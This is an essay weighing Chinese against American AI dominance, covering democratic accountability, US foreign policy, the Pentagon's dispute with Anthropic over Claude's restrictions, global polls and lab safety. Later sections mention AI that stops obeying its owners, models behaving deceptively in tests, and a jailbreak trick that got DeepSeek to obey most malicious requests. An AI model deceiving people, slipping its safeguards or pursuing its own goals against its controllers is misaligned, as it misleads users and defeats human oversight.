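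Better algorithms would make the problem harder. If a university could train a dangerous model on a few hundred ordinary chips, inspecting large data centres would no longer protect the Party. It would have to know what thousands of small groups were doing, which would require the cooperation of police and courts in almost every country. Some governments would refuse, and voters elsewhere would elect politicians who promised to refuse. Even if the Party had only wanted to be safe at home, it would then have to accept the risk or decide who could govern countries such as Canada.

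## Would Chinese AI dominance be worse than American AI dominance?

A grim forecast about the Party is a reason to favor an American lead only if American dominance would be better. For most people it probably would be, because Americans can still vote out their leaders, take them to court and publish their secrets. But these protections do much less for foreigners, they are under strain in the United States, and a president with an obedient AI might be able to ignore them.

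### How free countries correct mistakes

A Chinese official who exposed the secret collection of citizens' phone records could not expect any newspaper, court or legislature in China to act on it. American institutions did act after Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, gave journalists documents in June 2013 about the agency's secret collection of Americans' phone records. A federal appeals court ruled the programme illegal in May 2015, and Congress voted to end it the following month. But Snowden had to stay in Russia to avoid prosecution, and the agency kept most of its other powers.

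In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (2025), an online discussion, some contributors think this difference would matter a great deal. One argues that voters, judges, journalists and nonprofits could push an American AI project towards safer decisions, or stop anyone who tried to use it to seize power. The same contributor expects the world to hear less about dangerous mistakes in a Chinese project, citing Beijing's suppression of information about the origins of Covid. Another replies that leading labs publish little wherever they are. That may be true of their technical work, but employees of American labs have resigned over safety and publicly criticised their former employers, which is much riskier in China.

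Elections and courts can also be slow. In 1942 the American government interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens. The Supreme Court upheld the order that removed them from their homes, and Congress did not apologise until 1988. A president with a decisive AI advantage might need only a few months to make himself impossible to remove, and a court ruling against him after that would be too late.

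### Could a comfortable future still be a great loss?

A future under the Party might be comfortable. AI could make people rich and help planners avoid another Great Leap Forward, and the Party might loosen its grip if nobody could overthrow it. If humanity went on to settle other planets, the minorities that the Party persecutes today would be a tiny fraction of everyone who ever lived. (They would be a tiny fraction partly because the Party had assimilated them, which many people would consider a terrible wrong however happy everyone else was.)

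People who care most about the very long term worry that moral progress would stop under Chinese AI dominance. In 1800 slavery was legal in much of the world and almost no country let women vote. Reformers had to publish, organise and offend the authorities for decades before most people agreed with them. Nobody knows which of today's practices will look as bad in 200 years. Factory farming is an obvious candidate, and the treatment of AI systems could become another if some of them turn out to have feelings. A government that suppresses strange ideas would take longer to recognise such wrongs, and if it controlled the whole world permanently, there would be no other society where people were free to point them out.

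This argument can outweigh everything else if the best possible future is far better than a comfortable but stagnant one. If the stagnant future is worth 1 and the best future is worth 1,000, a freer world with a 5 percent chance of reaching the best future would have an expected value of about 51, while a Chinese-led world with a 1 percent chance would have an expected value of about 11. But if the best future were worth only 2, the values would be 1.05 and 1.01, and the difference would hardly matter. Nobody has a good way to choose between these numbers, so the argument is most persuasive to people who already believe that the future could be enormously better than a comfortable life.

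Taiwan is good evidence that the obstacle is the Party, not Chinese culture. Taiwanese people share much of the mainland's heritage, but they ended one-party rule and in 2019 became the first in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage. In 2015, mainland police held five feminists for 37 days for planning to hand out stickers against sexual harassment.

Still, the Party has sometimes made reforms faster than free countries. Its marriage law of 1950 banned forced marriages and gave women the right to divorce, while Swiss men did not let women vote in national elections until 1971. A dictatorship can very quickly impose a reform that its leaders like, but it is much worse at discovering good reforms that they don't like.

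Freedom also protects bad ideas. The belief that some people deserve to suffer forever has deep roots in Western religion, and a free society that spread into space might split into colonies that made their own rules, some of them horrifying. In a survey of more than 1,000 people that Clare Harris helped to analyse, 16 to 19 percent of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed extreme eternal punishment, compared with 10 to 14 percent of Americans. This gives some reason to doubt that China would do better, though the gap is small and online answers to such abstract questions are unreliable. A better objection to relying on freedom is that Americans have been free to campaign against factory farming for decades and still raise and kill about ten billion land animals a year. Free debate makes moral progress possible, but that progress may not come soon enough to affect how people use AI.

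### What Washington does to foreigners

Iranians and Guatemalans might reasonably doubt that American elections have ever benefited them. The CIA helped to overthrow Iran's elected prime minister in 1953 and Guatemala's elected president in 1954. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. In 2004, American voters re-elected George W. Bush, who had ordered the invasion of Iraq the year before over weapons that did not exist.

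The United States still uses force abroad. American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, and the United States and Israel went to war with Iran soon afterwards. In January 2025 Trump refused to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, an American ally. A new Chinese claim to another country's land would be strong evidence against Chinese restraint, so Trump's claim to Greenland should count as evidence against American restraint.

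Washington also pursues some of its foreign critics. In 2025 it sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court, mostly over cases involving Israel. One of them, Nicolas Guillou of France, said that American companies had closed his accounts and that he had trouble using banks even in Europe. These sanctions are far milder than kidnapping exiles or jailing their relatives. But an AI that could read everything published could recommend sanctions against thousands of people, and a dominant America would control more of the services they needed.

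America has also done things that China has not. It occupied Japan and western Germany after 1945, helped set up democracies there and then returned power to elected governments. Its AIDS programme has saved about 25 million lives by the US government's own estimate, mostly in Africa, although the Trump administration cut foreign aid sharply in 2025. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* includes one contributor's account that "America First" is controversial among American intellectuals, whereas people he spoke to in China could not see what other policy a country would have. A few conversations are weak evidence, but some American voters and politicians do defend foreigners' interests, and the Party allows no organised opposition that could do the same.

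### Whom would an American AI obey?

If America won the AI race, a small group of people would control the result, though people who want America to win often speak as if democracy itself would. Politicians who reach the presidency tend to want power as much as those who rise through the Chinese Communist Party.

The American constitution depends on officials who refuse improper orders. In January 2021 Trump pressed Vice-President Mike Pence to reject electoral votes from states Trump had lost, and Pence refused. Georgia's chief election official had already refused to "find" enough votes to change the result there. Replacing soldiers and clerks with AI would make a president less dependent on such people, just as it would make the Party less dependent on officers like Xu Qinxian. If the AI obeyed only the president, he could lose an election and stay in office. If it refused illegal orders,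 it might protect the constitution better than people do, but someone would have to decide which orders were illegal and make sure nobody retrained it.

Some people say they would rather trust the heads of American AI companies than either government. Those executives might hold power briefly, but a government that saw its survival at stake would probably take control of their systems, as Washington controlled the development of the atomic bomb. In February 2026, Washington threatened to do something similar on a smaller scale.

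### The Pentagon and Anthropic

That threat was part of a dispute over how the American military could use Anthropic's model, Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute in detail. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons could kill without a person making the decision.

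On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would call it a "supply chain risk", a label intended for suppliers that might compromise military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it.

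Anthropic went to court in San Francisco and Washington because Hegseth had used two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also noted that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a danger, and were still discussing the use of its Mythos model in sensitive work.

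The appeals court in Washington upheld Hegseth's other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held that a supplier could be a risk without meaning any harm, since the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic cannot turn Claude off remotely, but it shapes the model's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) adds that Katsas worried about restricted models shutting down during military operations. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had written the law to stop sabotage, and warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

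On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably grant the request because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

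The Pentagon has a reasonable argument too. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. In a democracy, elected officials are supposed to decide how the army fights, not Anthropic's executives. But the Pentagon could have switched suppliers without trying to ruin Anthropic, which had offered to help with the switch.

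A dispute like this could not have gone the same way in China. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised Chinese financial regulators in a speech. Within days the regulators stopped his company Ant Group from listing on the stock market, in what would have been the largest listing in history, and Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months. Amodei gave interviews throughout his dispute with the US government, and a judge ordered the government to back down.

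However, the courts were protecting a company's right to criticise the government, not protecting Americans from surveillance. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was about to finish replacing Claude in its classified work, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. Amodei had argued in an email that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. If he is right, only Congress can reliably forbid them. Journalists can at least find out about some of the Pentagon's arrangements with AI companies. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) used contracts that The Intercept had sued to obtain.

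The case protects foreigners even less. Anthropic's rules for the military already allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, and its ban on mass surveillance covered only Americans. Even if the company won every appeal, the Pentagon could still use AI for mass surveillance of people in other countries, such as the entire population of Brazil.

### What would change for three people?

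A teacher in Chengdu would probably gain less from American dominance than Americans expect. Aschenbrenner thinks a victorious United States would offer to stay out of Chinese affairs. The Party could then still read her messages, and she still could not vote. If Washington removed the Party instead, China might become a democracy like postwar Japan or collapse into violence like Iraq after 2003. Under Chinese dominance, she would live in the world's most powerful country and might share in its wealth, but she could lose any remaining hope of a different government. A Uyghur with relatives in prison would have much more reason to accept the risks of American intervention.

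It is unclear which government would share AI's wealth more generously. One contributor to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* expects the Party to do better, because American workers' pay has lagged behind productivity for about 50 years while the very rich have prospered. Another replies that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism" and prefers to spend on industry and military strength. If AI took most jobs, Americans might elect a government that paid everyone an income, while Chinese workers would have to rely on the Party's goodwill, particularly once it no longer needed their labour or feared their protests.

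An electrician in Ohio has the clearest reason to prefer American dominance. Under Chinese dominance, the Chinese government could decide which weapons his country built, whether it developed its own AI and perhaps what its newspapers printed about the Party. He would probably keep his local schools and courts, since the Chinese government has shown little interest in running other countries' internal affairs that don't affect it. American dominance would spare him this pressure, but it would protect his freedom only if presidents still left office after losing elections. A president who used AI to stay in power would be a greater danger to him than a distant government, because the electrician would live under that president's police.

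For everyone else, the answer depends on where they live.

| Home | Main danger from Chinese dominance | Main danger from American dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Beijing takes the island and ends its democracy | Washington trades away its support for the island |
| Denmark | Punishment for criticising the Party or sheltering exiles | Renewed pressure to hand over Greenland |
| Iran | Its rulers get better tools for finding dissidents | Another American attack |
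| Kenya | A president buys cheap surveillance to stay in office | Washington withdraws aid or AI services that people rely on |

The Taiwanese have the strongest reason to fear China, and many Iranians have good reason to fear America. A nurse in Nairobi might at first see little difference between Chinese and American dominance. But if she expected the dominant power to rule for centuries, she might prefer one whose citizens could object to how it treated her.

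The person who started the online discussion is from neither country and suggests that China's leaders are more intelligent than America's. Competent leaders would make fewer mistakes, but, as one contributor replies, intelligence is reassuring only in someone who cares about you. A clever government that wanted to control Kenya, for example, would be more dangerous than a foolish one.

### What people in other countries think

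Most people outside China and the United States do not seem to assume that America is the safer superpower. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 37 countries and found that a median of 51 percent of people viewed China favourably and 39 percent unfavourably. China was more popular than the United States in 25 of the countries, and people had more confidence in Xi than in Trump in 22. People in only six countries still preferred the United States, according to Michigan Public (2026).

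The New York Times' *Global opinion shifts towards favouring China over the US, poll finds* reports that America's median favourability fell from 48 to 36 percent in a year, while China's rose from 38 to 46 percent. The 46 percent is lower than Pew's 51 percent, probably because the comparison over time covers fewer countries. According to Pew data that Hiru News reprinted, the share of Canadians who liked the United States fell from 57 percent in 2023 to 33 percent in 2026, while the share who liked China rose from 14 to 44 percent.

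Pew did its interviews between February and May, partly during the Iran war, so some of the anger at America may fade. But the war cannot explain all of it. Gallup polled more than 130 countries in 2025, before the war, and found median approval of 36 percent for China's leadership and 31 percent for America's. Median disapproval was higher than approval for both, at 37 percent for China and 48 percent for the United States.

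The polls are a better guide to how people feel about Trump than to whom they would trust with a decisive AI advantage. Pew Research Center (2026) notes that in the later years of Biden's presidency, people in most countries had more confidence in him than in Xi. China may also be popular partly because it has not had the power to order most countries around. A median also gives every country the same weight, so opinion in Argentina, which has little to fear from China's navy, counts as much as opinion in the Philippines, which is near it.

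Still, the polls weaken the claim that the world would consent to American dominance. People in most countries might willingly accept Washington's rules on AI if they trusted it. Without that trust, Washington would have to offer them more or force them to obey, and coercion would make American dominance more like the future that its supporters fear from China.

### Who would keep control of the AI?

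All these comparisons assume that the winner's AI does what it is told. If it doesn't, the AI's own goals would matter more than the winner's politics.

American researchers do much more public work on this problem. In the 2025 discussion, a contributor asked where to find Chinese equivalents of METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, or of the safety policies that leading American labs had published. The contributor suspected that much Chinese safety research aimed to stop chatbots from making things up or saying something politically embarrassing.

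China has since narrowed the gap a little. In February 2025, several of its research institutions formed an association as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. That July, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks, including loss of control. Andrew Yao, one of China's most celebrated computer scientists, has joined the Western AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in warning that people could lose control of advanced AI.

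The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, graded eight AI companies on safety in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, DeepSeek a D and Alibaba a D−. The American company Meta also got a D, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from superintelligence. Companies earn higher grades partly by publishing what they do, so the grades may underrate Chinese labs that do safety work privately. Going by these grades, the best American labs seem to be ahead on safety, but no lab seems close to solving the problem.

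Tests of Chinese and American models give mixed results. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model obeyed 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. This measures how easily criminals can misuse a model, not whether it might turn against its owners. There is little sign so far that training models to repeat the Party's version of history also makes them better liars, as some people fear. In one comparison of openly available models, the Chinese GLM-5 behaved deceptively in 14.5 percent of cases, while two OpenAI models did so in 47 and 59 percent. But these were not OpenAI's leading models, so they are a poor guide to the most advanced American ones.

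Technical work may not be enough if a government has to stop a dangerous project. China might be better able to stop one if the Party gives its officials the off switches that Shih expects. The US government has been reluctant to interfere with American labs on safety grounds. According to *When the Court Said Orwellian*, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 gave speed priority over "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably pursue its makers' goals. American companies have not made up for this by restraining themselves. In 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more powerful systems unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures.

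A government can use its authority to stop a dangerous AI only if it knows the AI is dangerous. A Chinese engineer who noticed a problem would have to report it privately to superiors, who might prefer not to hear about it, as Wuhan's officials did in 2019. An American engineer whose managers ignored her could go to a newspaper or a senator. American dominance is probably safer if safety depends mainly on research and open criticism. But if it depends on a government's willingness to halt its own leading project, neither country has shown that it would do so with the other close behind.

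The size of the lead also affects safety. America has far more computing power, so a Chinese lead would probably be narrow, and both countries would feel pressure to cut corners on safety. An American lead could be large enough for its labs to spend some months on safety before building the next system, though they might use that time to get further ahead instead. But if China did take the lead, the state might have merged its labs into one project, which would at least end the race among Chinese companies.

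### A few months more or less

Washington can rarely choose between a world with only American AI and one with only Chinese AI. A contributor to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* describes a more realistic choice between two cases in which America builds very powerful AI first. China follows 6 to 12 months later in one case and 3 to 6 months later in the other. Chip controls, protection against theft and a pause in American research could all change that gap, but each would have a much smaller effect on which country leads at the end.

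A policy of building faster in order to stay ahead is worth its risks only if:

Δp × D > Δr × L

Here Δp is how much the policy reduces the chance of Chinese dominance, and D is how much worse Chinese dominance would be than the likely alternative. Δr is how much the policy raises the chance of losing control of AI, and L is how bad that would be. An L of 100 and a D of 40 would make Chinese dominance very bad, but not as bad as losing control. With those values, hurrying gains 0.4 if it cuts the chance of Chinese dominance from 5 to 4 percent, but loses 1 if it also raises the chance of losing control from 10 to 11 percent. The policy would then do more harm than good.

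Someone who thinks much worse of the Party might set D at 80, but the gain would still be only 0.8. With D at 40, a policy that cut the chance of Chinese dominance by five percentage points would gain 2, which would justify the same risk. Chip controls could pass the test more easily, because they can lengthen America's lead without making anyone in America build faster.
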